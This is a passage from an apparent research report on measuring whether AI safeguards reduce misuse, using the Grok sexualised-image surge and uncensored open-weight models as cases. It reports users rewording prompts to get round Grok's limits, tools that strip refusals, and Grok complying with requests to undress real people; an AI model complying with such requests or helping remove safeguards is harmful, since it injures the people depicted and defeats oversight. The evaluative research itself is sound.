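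Only one of these 70 choices matches the strict group exactly, so the probability of such a clear result by chance, known as the p-value, is 1/70, or 1.4%. More data on these eight developers cannot lower it. If the researchers would also have reported the opposite result as a finding, the p-value doubles to 2.9%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/20 with six developers, three of them strict, and 1/6 with four developers, two of them strict.

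The strict and lax developers also have to separate almost perfectly. If one of the four strict developers has more misuse than two of the lax ones, a rank-based version of the test gives a p-value of 4/70, or 5.7%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. A single developer with unusually good detection could cause this result.

Matching makes this problem worse. If researchers arrange the eight developers in four pairs, one strict and one lax in each, the strict developer has a one in two chance of coming out ahead in each pair by luck. The smallest possible p-value rises to 1/16, or 6.3%, so the result would miss the threshold even if the strict developer came out ahead in all four pairs. Researchers may still prefer the matched comparison, since a small p-value means little if the groups aren't comparable. A permutation test assumes that strictness is unrelated to everything else that affects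 misuse, and its result doesn't show whether that is true.

Researchers can learn more from the same developers by comparing different harms on each service, as suggested earlier. If a developer's model refuses nearly all requests about trafficking but few about surveillance, trafficking should make up an unusually small share of its misuse compared with other developers. If all eight developers fitted this pattern and their results were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1/256. The comparison would still be misleading if developers put their strongest safeguards on the harms their own users were most likely to attempt.

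## Comparing one service before and after its safeguards changed

Comparing one service before and after its safeguards change avoids many of the problems of comparing developers, because the service's price, its reputation and most of its users usually stay the same. Suppose a service has 1,000 cases of misuse a week, tightens its safeguards, and then has 300. Misuse has fallen by 70%, but some of that fall might have happened without the tighter safeguards. Researchers have two standard ways to estimate how much.

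### Interrupted time series and difference-in-differences

In an interrupted time series analysis, researchers fit a trend to the weeks before the change, extend it beyond the change, and compare it with the actual counts. If misuse had already been falling by 30 cases a week, the trend alone would have brought it from 1,000 to 700 in ten weeks. A count of 300 in the tenth week would mean a reduction of 400 / 700, or 57%.

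The usual model is

cases in week t = a + b × t + c × A + d × A × (t − T)

where T is the week of the change, and A is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. The numbers a and b describe the original level and trend, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in the trend afterwards. A filter that works well until users find a way round it would have a large negative c and a positive d. An average of the weeks after the change would hide this.

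Difference-in-differences adds a comparison service whose safeguards did not change. Suppose misuse there fell from 400 cases a week to 320 over the same period, a drop of 20%, perhaps because of a holiday or a police operation. If the first service would also have fallen by 20%, it would have had 800 cases a week without the new safeguards. It had 300, so the safeguards reduced misuse by 500 / 800, or 62.5%, not 70%. In general:

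reduction = 1 − (after / before on the changed service) / (after / before on the comparison service)

Researchers could instead subtract the comparison service's fall of 80 cases, which would give an expected count of 920 and a reduction of 67%. Percentages usually make more sense when the services differ in size, because a holiday that keeps a fifth of offenders away from one service will probably keep about a fifth away from the other.

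### Checking the assumptions

The estimate of 62.5% is right only if misuse on the two services would have changed in the same proportion without the new safeguards. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether misuse on the two services changed in proportion before the safeguards were introduced. The first service had 2.5 times as many cases as the second just before the change. If the ratio had stayed between 2.4 and 2.6 for the previous six months, the assumption would be plausible. If it had varied between 1 and 4, a fall to about 0.9 would be much weaker evidence that the safeguards reduced misuse.

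Researchers can also check the result by repeating the calculation as if the safeguards had changed on other dates. If they did this for 30 earlier weeks, when nothing changed, and got results between a 15% reduction and a 12% increase, a reduction of 62.5% would stand out clearly. This would be weaker evidence than 30 independent tests, because one week's misuse tends to resemble the next week's.

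This comparison assumes that nothing else affecting misuse changed on only one of the services at the same time. A company that tightens its safeguards may also hire investigators, raise its prices or lose users to a rival. The comparison also assumes that the company counted misuse the same way before and after the change, and that the change did not affect misuse on the comparison service. If blocked users move to that service, its count rises and the safeguards look more effective than they are.

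It helps to report how wrong the main assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, if misuse would have fallen by 40% anyway, the safeguards' effect would be 50%. They would have had no effect only if misuse would have fallen by 70% anyway, three and a half times as much as it fell on the comparison service.

Timing is harder to deal with because companies often tighten safeguards in response to a recent surge in misuse, and surges tend to fade whether or not anyone acts. Comparing the worst week with a week two months later will make almost any response look successful.

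### The surge in Grok images

X limited Grok's image generation in January 2026 in response to the large number of requests to undress people. Several outside groups had been counting Grok's public posts, so this is a rare chance to test the methods on a real change in safeguards.

The surge has no clear starting date. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that Grok's website had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content since August 2025. On X, The Quint, an Indian news site, found a successful request to undress someone from 17 December and hundreds of such requests by 30 December. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, dates the launch of the image feature to 29 December. Interest rose sharply after Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini on 31 December.

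*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data from an analytics company to count all the images Grok posted, sexualised or not. The count rose fourteenfold, from 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's post to more than 4.4 million in the next nine (31 December to 8 January). To estimate how many were sexualised, the reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

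The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the resulting estimate of 3 million sexualised images in total. With a sample this large, the margin of error from random sampling is less than one percentage point.

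How CCDH defined a sexualized image matters far more than how it sampled. It counted photorealistic images of people in underwear or swimwear, as well as more explicit ones. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH did not take users' prompts into account, so its figure mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who don't exist. The 3 million figure is therefore not an estimate of NSII, although many of the images probably were NSII.

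Two other estimates cover parts of the same period. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first AI Forensics report, examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire". Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, followed Grok's account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, which made up 85% of its output, according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026).

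### The two limits

On 9 January, X restricted image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers. It also said it would block all users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal.

Even these dates are slightly uncertain. Conger and colleagues put the first limit on 8 January, and AI Forensics lists the second under 15 January, perhaps because of time zones. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reported for the German broadcaster DW that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether between the two limits. A study using daily data should leave out 8 to 15 January and compare the days before and after, but a study of each limit separately would need those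 days.

Users could get around both limits. TechSpot (2026) reported that the paywall applied only to people who asked for an image by replying to Grok in public. Free users could still edit pictures on X's desktop site or by pressing on an image in its app, and nothing changed in the separate Grok app. After the second limit, reporters using free accounts in Britain, where the geographic block applied, could still use Grok to undress women in photographs, often just by rewording the request.

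AI Forensics came closest to a before-and-after measurement. It found that the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. AI Forensics reasonably took this as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards. But the share had already fallen by the day X announced its block on editing. X may have switched the block on before announcing it, the paywall may have driven away the users who most wanted these pictures, or the trend may have been fading.

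The paywall greatly changed who was using the tool. Verified users, who pay for a subscription, made 22% of the images before it and nearly all of them afterwards. If 10% of verified users' images had shown people in minimal attire all along, compared with 65% of everyone else's, the overall share before the paywall would have been 53% (0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 65%), and the paywall would have reduced it to 10% without any new refusals. A gap that large between the two groups seems unlikely, and one woman whom users had targeted told Nolan that many of the accounts involved were already verified. Comparing verified users' images before and after 9 January would separate the effect of the change in users from that of any new refusals.

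The share of images showing minimal attire also doesn't reflect any fall in the total number of images. If verified users had kept making images at the same rate and everyone else had stopped, there would have been 22 images for every 100 before, and the number showing minimal attire would have fallen from 53 to about 2. That is a 96% drop in the number, compared with an 81% drop in the share.

Tests by Reuters suggest that the model itself had changed little. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, nine reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) on 14 to 16 January and 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only seven of the 24 unsuccessful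 prompts got a message calling the request inappropriate. For others, Grok didn't respond, gave an error message or returned a picture of someone else.

Meanwhile, Grok's public account was no longer producing images in such large numbers. If the same model ran behind both, most of the change on X came from restrictions around the model, not from safety training. This is an inference, because X did not say what its "technological measures" were. Even a perfect estimate of how much the January limits reduced misuse might therefore be almost useless for estimating the effect of safety training.

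### The Delft study

The most careful measurement came later, in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), from Delft University of Technology. The researchers collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. Ten accounts visited Grok's replies page at random times each day and saved the most recent exchanges, about 20 at a time. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the images were still available in 50,041.

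An open-weight model, Qwen3.5, screened the text and pictures in each of these conversations and flagged 2,643 in which a user had explicitly asked for NSII and Grok had complied. One of the researchers then reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations screened. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding these lowers the share to 2.94%.

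The daily share was mostly in the low single digits and peaked just above 6%, so the problem persisted after the limits and was not confined to one day. But Fontana and colleagues point out that they have no comparable data from before either limit, so they can't say whether NSII had become more or less common.

### Why subtracting the figures would mislead

These are the main estimates of how much of Grok's output on X was sexualised:

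| Source | Dates | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, real or invented | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |
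| AI Forensics | 13 and 14 January | Images of people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user asked for NSII and Grok complied | 2.94% to 3.05% |

Comparing 65% before the limits with 3% after them gives a reduction of 95%, but that result depends on which earlier estimate is used. The four estimates from before the limits differ by more than a factor of two, although they describe the same Grok account within two weeks of one another.

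The Delft definition is much narrower than CCDH's. CCDH's includes a picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person. They also counted conversations, whereas CCDH counted images. Human reviewers removed 42% of the conversations that Qwen3.5 had flagged, and without this review the Delft figure would have been 5.3%. CCDH's 65%, by contrast, is based on an AI tool's classifications.

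Missing images make the Delft share somewhat uncertain. If all 1,436 conversations whose pictures had disappeared involved NSII, it would be 5.8%. That is an extreme case, but pictures that users or moderators delete are probably worse than average.

The denominator may have changed even more than the numerator. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in late December requested images. In the Delft sample, only 2.5% of conversations contained an image that Grok had made. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts requests and the other counts results, but the tenfold gap suggests that image generation on X had become much rarer.

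Even with better data, the surge would make the effect of the limits hard to estimate. An interrupted time series needs a stable trend to extend, and Grok's output had risen fourteenfold in nine days. Suppose Grok had made 1 million images in the nine days after the paywall. If output would otherwise have stayed at 4.4 million, the limits reduced it by 77%. If it would have risen another fourteenfold, to 62 million, they reduced it by 98%. If the craze would have ended and output would have returned to 311,762, the limits didn't reduce it at all, since 1 million is about three times that level. The data from before the limits can't show which of these scenarios is closest.

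The rise isn't good evidence about safeguards either. It followed a new feature and enormous publicity, and nobody has shown that X weakened Grok's refusals at the time.

Grok's public account very likely produced far fewer sexualised images after mid-January than at the height of the surge. The evidence doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the limits, or how much the paywall, the geographic block and the block on editing each contributed.

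### A better study of Grok

A better study would apply one definition to the whole period. The Delft definition would be best because it concerns real people and uses both the request and the picture. Researchers who still have images and prompts from December and January could classify them all with the same model, then have the same people review a random sample from each week without knowing the dates.

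Researchers would have to use copies of the images saved at the time. Of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, only 29 were still in public posts on 15 January. Anyone who started collecting then would have missed most of them, making the period before the limits look better than it was. Researchers should also date images by when Grok made them. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that Grok's platform still hosted explicit AI-generated content, but this could include images made before the limits.

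Researchers should count both requests and results daily. Suppose requests for NSII fall from 10,000 a day to 4,000, and the share that Grok fulfils falls from 90% to 20%. Successful requests then fall by 91%, from 9,000 a day to 800. If people had kept making 10,000 requests a day, 2,000 would have succeeded, so the lower success rate alone accounts for a 78% reduction. The rest comes from people asking less often, perhaps because of the paywall, because they had lost interest, or because they expected a refusal.

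Grok is one of the few chatbots for which outsiders can make this comparison, because many of the requests it refuses are public. Fontana and colleagues examined only conversations that produced an image, but the other 2 million conversations in their collection may well include refused requests. Keyword searches are a poor substitute. CIR's search found only about 1,600 requests in an hour, when Grok was posting an average of about 20,000 images an hour.

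Researchers could also use Grok's other images as a comparison group for the paywall, which applied to every kind of picture. In the AI Forensics data, people in minimal attire appeared in 53% of images in late December and at most 10% in mid-January. The ratio of these images to others fell from 1.13 to 0.11, or by about 90%. This would be the effect of the block on editing if the paywall and the passing of time had reduced both kinds of image by the same proportion. But the craze was about undressing people, so those requests probably faded faster than others, and the 90% is more likely to be too high than too low.

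Countries with the geographic block can also be compared with countries without it. For example, if NSII requested from countries with the block fell by 90% and NSII requested from elsewhere fell by 80%, the block would have halved what remained (10% instead of 20%). This comparison measures only what the block added to the worldwide limits, which began at about the same time.

The main weakness of that design is that it compares users by country. Britain has the block, but X described the other countries with it only as places where such images are illegal. Users can disguise where they are, and CIR could not find a location for four of the 20 most active accounts it examined. The company could use connection records to assign most users to a country, but an outside team would have to drop many accounts or guess their locations. Countries where the images are illegal may also have had more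 press coverage and more fear of prosecution.

A few users can distort the results, as on 4chan. In the Delft data, 170 people who made repeated requests accounted for 56% of the confirmed cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20%. If those nine had lost interest in March, NSII would have fallen by a fifth even if the safeguards had stayed the same. A study should therefore calculate its margins of error by user.

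The European Union's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first days of December 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Researchers could compare users in Europe with users elsewhere, before and after the ban, if someone was already collecting daily data in the autumn. Companies might apply the rules worldwide, which would leave no comparison group, or they might have complied early. Earlier evidence on such laws is discouraging, because a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, cited by Fontana and colleagues, found that a new American law did not reduce activity on three forums used for making NSII.

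Regulators could make such studies much easier. X has submitted its first quarterly report to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag (Ofcom, 2026). A similar report on image editing, with daily counts of requests, refusals and images by country, would supply most of the data the Grok studies lack.

### Experiments a developer could run

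A developer can introduce a new safeguard to randomly chosen groups of users in turn. Suppose it divides 4 million accounts into four equal groups and gives the safeguard to one more group each week. In the second week, the two groups with the safeguard have 160 cases of misuse and the two without it have 400, a reduction of 60%. Allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between 52% and 67%. Publicity, holidays and fading crazes affect all four groups equally, so they can't explain the difference.

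This design can isolate the effect of safety training. The developer would give some groups the current model and others a copy with further training to refuse, while keeping filters, prices and monitoring identical. Nobody would get less protection than before. However, the comparison would measure only the effect of the additional training, not of all the model's safety training.

Offenders with several accounts could make the safeguard look more effective than it is. If a quarter of the 240 apparently prevented cases had moved to accounts in groups still waiting for the safeguard, those groups would have 460 cases instead of 400. The safeguard would then appear to reduce misuse by 65%, when the real reduction was 45%. Developers can limit this by using payment details or phone numbers to link accounts, then assigning people instead of accounts to groups. They could also assign whole countries,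 which makes switching harder but leaves far fewer units to compare.

Filters allow a second design, which economists call regression discontinuity. Many filters give each request a risk score and block those above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, the filter lets through requests that score 0.79 and blocks those that score 0.81, though the two groups are almost the same. Any sharp difference in what happens next is probably due to the block.

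A good outcome to measure is whether the user obtained the harmful content within a day, by any wording. Whether the filter blocked the request is not a suitable outcome, because the user can rephrase it. Suppose 90% of users whose requests fell just below the blocking threshold obtained the content, compared with 40% of those just above it, who had to rephrase. The block then lowered the chance of success by 50 percentage points. An estimate that assumed no blocked user obtained the content would have put the reduction at 90 points.

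This comparison works only if users can't control which side of the threshold their requests fall on. People who learn what the filter allows may adjust their wording until it just passes, and requests from the most determined offenders will then cluster slightly below the threshold. Researchers can look for this by checking whether an unusual number of requests score 0.79. The result also applies only to borderline requests. A filter might do little about ambiguous requests while stopping nearly all the blatant ones, or the reverse.

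Safety training has no such threshold, because the model doesn't normally produce a risk score before it refuses. Kireyev's comparison of users who got different answers to nearly identical prompts is the closest equivalent. A developer could improve on it by following the same people for weeks and recording whether they later misused the service.

### Ethics

The people who would suffer most from these experiments are third parties, such as a woman whose photograph a user alters. She has no say in whether that user's account gets a safeguard this week or next month, and the developer can't ask for her consent because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be.

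Introducing a safeguard in random order is easiest to defend when the developer can't give it to everyone at once, or has real doubts about whether it does more good than harm. A new rule for refusing questions about computer security, for example, might stop some attacks but also hinder defenders, so a few weeks of comparison could prevent a lasting mistake. But no finding would justify delaying a safeguard against sexual images of children that was ready and expected to work. For cases between these two, an outside ethics board should approve the plan, and the developer should agree beforehand on what result would lead it to end the comparison and give everyone the safeguard.

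The threshold design is easier to justify because it uses decisions the filter makes anyway, so nobody goes without protection for the sake of research. Its main risk is to privacy, since the developer has to track what people do after a request.

Outside researchers have had trouble getting data from X. The Delft team asked X for data in late 2025 under the European rules that give researchers access to public posts, and X refused. The team's ethics board approved the study, but the researchers acknowledge that the accounts they used to collect data probably broke X's rules. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research on sexualised images by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. If only researchers willing to take such risks can study a platform,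 there will be few independent checks on what it reports about itself.

Studying the material can harm people too. Fontana and colleagues had only one person review the 2,643 flagged conversations so that fewer of them would see disturbing images, but this made the count less reliable. They published only broad categories of request to avoid giving offenders a list of prompts that work. The Reuters reporters avoided creating new victims by using photographs of themselves and their colleagues, and they did not ask for nudity. Researchers could repeat a test like theirs every week with consenting adults to detect when a service's refusals changed, even if the company never announced it.

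## Open models with and without their safety training

Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals and share the result, so many of these models are available in both original and uncensored versions. Comparing the two versions holds price, privacy, hardware and nearly all of the model's abilities constant.

Comparing an open model with and without its safety training removes most of the confounders that affect comparisons between developers, but users still choose which version to download. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if its developer released it without safety training. The developer instead trains it to refuse, so 950 of those people download an uncensored version and the other 50 give up. Nearly all the misuse now involves the uncensored version, so someone comparing the two versions directly would conclude that safety training stopped almost everyone, when it stopped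 5%. Researchers need to know how many people gave up, which means counting misuse of both versions together.

### How well the two versions match

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested how much a model changes when it loses its refusals. They used two families of open-weight language models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They gave each version a score:

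effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. These questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of 1,111 openly dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks that the model answers. The safety gap is the altered version's score minus the original's.

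These are the biology results for six of the models, using one of the two removal methods that Dombrowski and colleagues tried:

| Model | Accuracy (original → altered) | Compliance (original → altered) | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% → 56% | 2% → 67% | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% → 74% | 0% → 98% | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 99% | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% → 65% | 75% → 92% | 0.10 |
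| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% → 74% | 43% → 99% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 98% | 0.65 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the two versions match well on knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between them widens as models grow. This is broadly right, but Llama 3.3 70B has a smaller gap than the 8B model because the original 70B model refuses less. In the Qwen family, about three-fifths of the widening between the 1.5B and 72B models comes from the larger original refusing more, and the rest comes from the altered version becoming more dangerous.

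The original models differ in how often they refuse. The original Qwen 2.5 1.5B already answers three-quarters of the dangerous requests, so its refusals give people little reason to look for an uncensored version. Researchers could compare demand for uncensored versions of strict and lax models, adjusting for each original's popularity. If demand were no higher for uncensored versions of the strict models, people would probably be choosing them for some other reason.

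The versions with and without refusals also differ in other ways. The method in the table barely affected the quality of answers to 100 trivia questions (93% to 92% for Llama 3.1 8B), but the other method lowered it to 70%. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found subtler changes in models betting on financial markets. Given the same evidence, versions without refusals bet on a rise 7 to 12 percentage points more often. Removing refusals also made one model family less confident and another more confident. Such changes probably matter little for a request for a phishing email, but they could affect an agent planning a long operation.

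Versions that people share may also refuse more often than those made in a laboratory. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* tested a sample of shared models altered in the same general way as those in the table. The altered models answered 68% of harmful prompts, compared with 13% for their originals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports that 20 altered models answered 80% and unaltered models answered 19%, though these were not matched pairs. The prompts differ between studies, but a study that assumed uncensored models never refuse would overstate the difference between altered and unaltered models.

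Some models not labeled "uncensored" also belong with the uncensored models in the comparison. Dombrowski and colleagues found that training on harmless material could accidentally weaken refusals, raising Llama 3.1 8B's compliance on the biology requests to as much as 86%. Researchers should therefore test how readily each model refuses instead of relying on its name.

The safety gap measures potential harm, because the score reflects what a model would supply if asked. A model with a gap of 0.73 causes no extra harm if nobody downloads the altered version, or if everyone who does could have found the same material in a library. The score is also only a proxy for potential harm, because it combines knowledge shown on harmless questions with willingness shown on dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it will be too high if models answer dangerous questions less accurately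 than harmless ones.

### The 10a Labs count

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring use. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uncensored language models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals (the first uncensored version of a model, not the developer's release) and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original. Compressed copies need less memory, so they run on ordinary computers.

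They then searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. They classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of refusals. They classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous. Of all the applications, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were security tools and 16% processed documents.

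The figure of 411 is uncertain because GPT-5 alone classified the applications and nobody checked a sample by hand. If it correctly identified 90% of malicious applications and 90% of the others, the earlier formula for classifier errors would put the true share at about 19% (308 applications) rather than 25%. The definition of "malicious" affects the count even more. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 229 GitHub applications that used uncensored models and classed only 14 (6%) as malicious, all for sexual or otherwise offensive role-play and stories, including an imitation of Hitler. It described most of the rest as having benign purposes, while 10a Labs had no benign category.

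The number of applications also doesn't measure how often people misused them. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 "stars" (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), or seven each on average, but any one of them may have had no users besides its author, or thousands who left no star.

This count can't reliably be compared with earlier ones to measure growth, because the three studies used different search terms and definitions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 11,598 uncensored models by July 2025, including models that never had much safety training to remove. Sokhansanj's survey found 8,608 repositories (pages that each hold a model's files) by September 2025, and 10a Labs found 12,360 by March 2026, including merged models and training datasets. Taken at face value, these counts would mean that the total fell by a quarter in two months and then rose by 44% in six.

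Counting models under a single label gives better evidence of a trend. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hugging Face listed about 600 models altered by one popular method in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026. Some of this increase could come from more people using the label.

### A sudden rise in supply

A free tool released in November 2025 automated the removal of refusals, which had previously required specialist knowledge. 10a Labs found 132 models made with it that month, more than half of the uncensored models published in November. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

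The tool probably caused much of this rise, but perhaps not all of it. It accounted for 54% of new models in early 2026. If that share held throughout the four and a half months, people made about 183 models a month with the tool and 155 without it, and 155 is about three-quarters more than the earlier average of 89. The tool's true share may be higher, because 10a Labs couldn't identify the tool behind 38% of all the originals. The average of 89 also doesn't show any growth within the earlier period. If output had already reached 150 a month by October, for example, it only slightly more than doubled after that. The data also leave out models that people deleted before 10a Labs collected it, which makes the counts for the earlier months too low.

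The growth in applications, by contrast, sped up in mid-2025, months before the tool existed. Programmers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs links the acceleration to Ollama, a program that makes it easy to download and run models. In their documentation, 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. A single family of uncensored models, which Ollama offers by default, was used in 30% of the applications.

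This order of events suggests that ease of installation mattered more to programmers than the number of uncensored models. A shortage was probably not holding them back, since nearly 2,000 originals already existed by November 2025 and most programmers needed only one that worked.

Safety training may still make a difference to misuse. Uncensored versions were already plentiful before the tool added more, and a test of safety training would need a time when they were scarce. The data also end soon after the change. A programmer who discovered a new model in December might not have published an application until summer, too late to be counted.

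The link with Ollama is uncertain as well. Ollama became popular gradually, so there is no clear date that separates before from after. It also made every open-weight model easier to run, so part of the growth may reflect general enthusiasm for running AI at home. 10a Labs counted only applications built on uncensored models, and it would help to compare them with applications built on ordinary versions of the same models. Suppose the monthly number of uncensored applications rose from 30 to 160, while the number of ordinary ones rose from 1,000 to 4,000. The first group grew 5.3-fold and the second fourfold, so the uncensored group gained only a third relative to the ordinary one.

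### Why downloads are poor evidence

Download counts are the easiest figure to find for how much people use a model. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) consider them the best available measure of adoption, but only after careful corrections. Hugging Face counts every request for certain files, including those that only check whether a file exists, according to its *Models Download Stats* page. Its standard figures also include repeat downloads by the same user, according to its *Hub documentation*.

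Many downloads are automated. Longpre and colleagues found that outdated software keeps downloading old models that nobody then uses. To limit this, they counted at most one download per user per day and, in their main measures, ignored models more than a year old. Other researchers can apply the age limit, but the daily limit requires Hugging Face's internal records.

A few models also make up a large share of any download total. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 249 of 714,018 models received 80% of all downloads. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, three models that the French company Mistral released itself account for about a quarter of all downloads of "uncensored" models. Businesses and students use the Mistral models for ordinary work, so a rise in their downloads would be almost no evidence of greater demand for models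 without refusals.

Download counts can also understate use. A person can download a model once, use it for years, and pass copies to friends. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that a third of the uncensored models had spread from Hugging Face to at least one of five other sites. A company can also download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers. One erotic role-play service in the study ran on two uncensored models and had more than 14,000 active users.

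Even a perfect count of users would include people who aren't misusing the model. Michigan Public describes security researchers who use uncensored models for work, and says police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. It also reports that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used one to research explosives. Each of these people might appear in the statistics as a single download.

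Download totals are a poor guide to how many people misuse uncensored models. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of these models. If each user accounts for 1 to 50 downloads, and 0.1% to 10% of users misuse the model, the number of people misusing one is between about 900 and 4.3 million. A single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads, so uncensored models are a small part of the market, but their users could still include most of the people with harmful intentions.

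Scanning the internet for running models avoids some of these problems. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 computers running Ollama that anyone could reach online. At least 201 of them, about 0.1%, used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. This figure counts instructions rather than altered models, and includes only those the scan could read. A similar scan could record which computers have a known uncensored version of a model installed. It would still miss properly secured computers, which presumably include those of most people who want to hide what they are doing.

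### Does removable safety training prevent any misuse?

This evidence could mean that safety training on an open-weight model has no effect on misuse beyond delaying an offender by an afternoon at most. The uncensored version can give the same information as the original, is free and is already online. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now remove a model's refusals.

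The other reading is that many people never get that far, because they may not know that uncensored models exist, may not manage to install one, or may find the results disappointing. The growth in applications that accompanied Ollama fits this reading, since making models slightly easier to run would hardly matter if the effort had never deterred anyone. But people who write applications are programmers, and an angry teenager or a small-time fraudster may respond differently.

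Running a model at home requires a suitable computer whether or not the model refuses, so this requirement alone isn't an effect of safety training. But safety training can force someone who would have used a large model online to run a smaller one at home. People can use many ordinary open-weight models through a website, without special hardware, but uncensored versions are harder to find there. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one among 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

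The smaller model will usually be less useful. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of entries were models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on ordinary computers. Dombrowski and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 46% of the computer security questions correctly, compared with 62% for the 405B model. Each question had four choices, so guessing would give 25%.

Criminals sometimes prefer a mainstream service. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes an "uncensored" tool that someone posted on a crime forum in February 2025. It appeared to run on Grok, a closed model, although free uncensored models were widely available. The maker may have wanted better answers or to spare customers from installing anything. The advantage in convenience is shrinking, however. 10a Labs found a company selling online access to uncensored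 models from $0.20 per million input tokens (fragments of words).

The claim that safety training has no effect on misuse seems too strong, at least for casual users without much skill. It may be nearly true for skilled offenders who already run their own models. The existing studies don't show how much misuse comes from each group. They also cover language models, while most of the images in the CISPA study of 4chan came from open-weight image generators, where safety training plays a smaller part.

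Researchers could measure the effort directly by giving volunteers a harmless task that the original model refuses, such as writing a crude insult about a fictional character, and asking them to complete it with any open-weight model they can find. Effort would be a weak deterrent if 90% succeeded within an hour and could be a strong one if only 20% did, although offenders might be more persistent than volunteers.

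Companies that offer models with and without safety training on one website could supply better evidence. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 71% of the web applications with an uncensored model also offered a closed model or one with its safety training intact. These companies' records would show how many people switch to the uncensored model after a refusal and how many stop asking. Switching takes only a click, so the share who switch would probably be an upper limit on the share who would do so if they had to find and install a model themselves.

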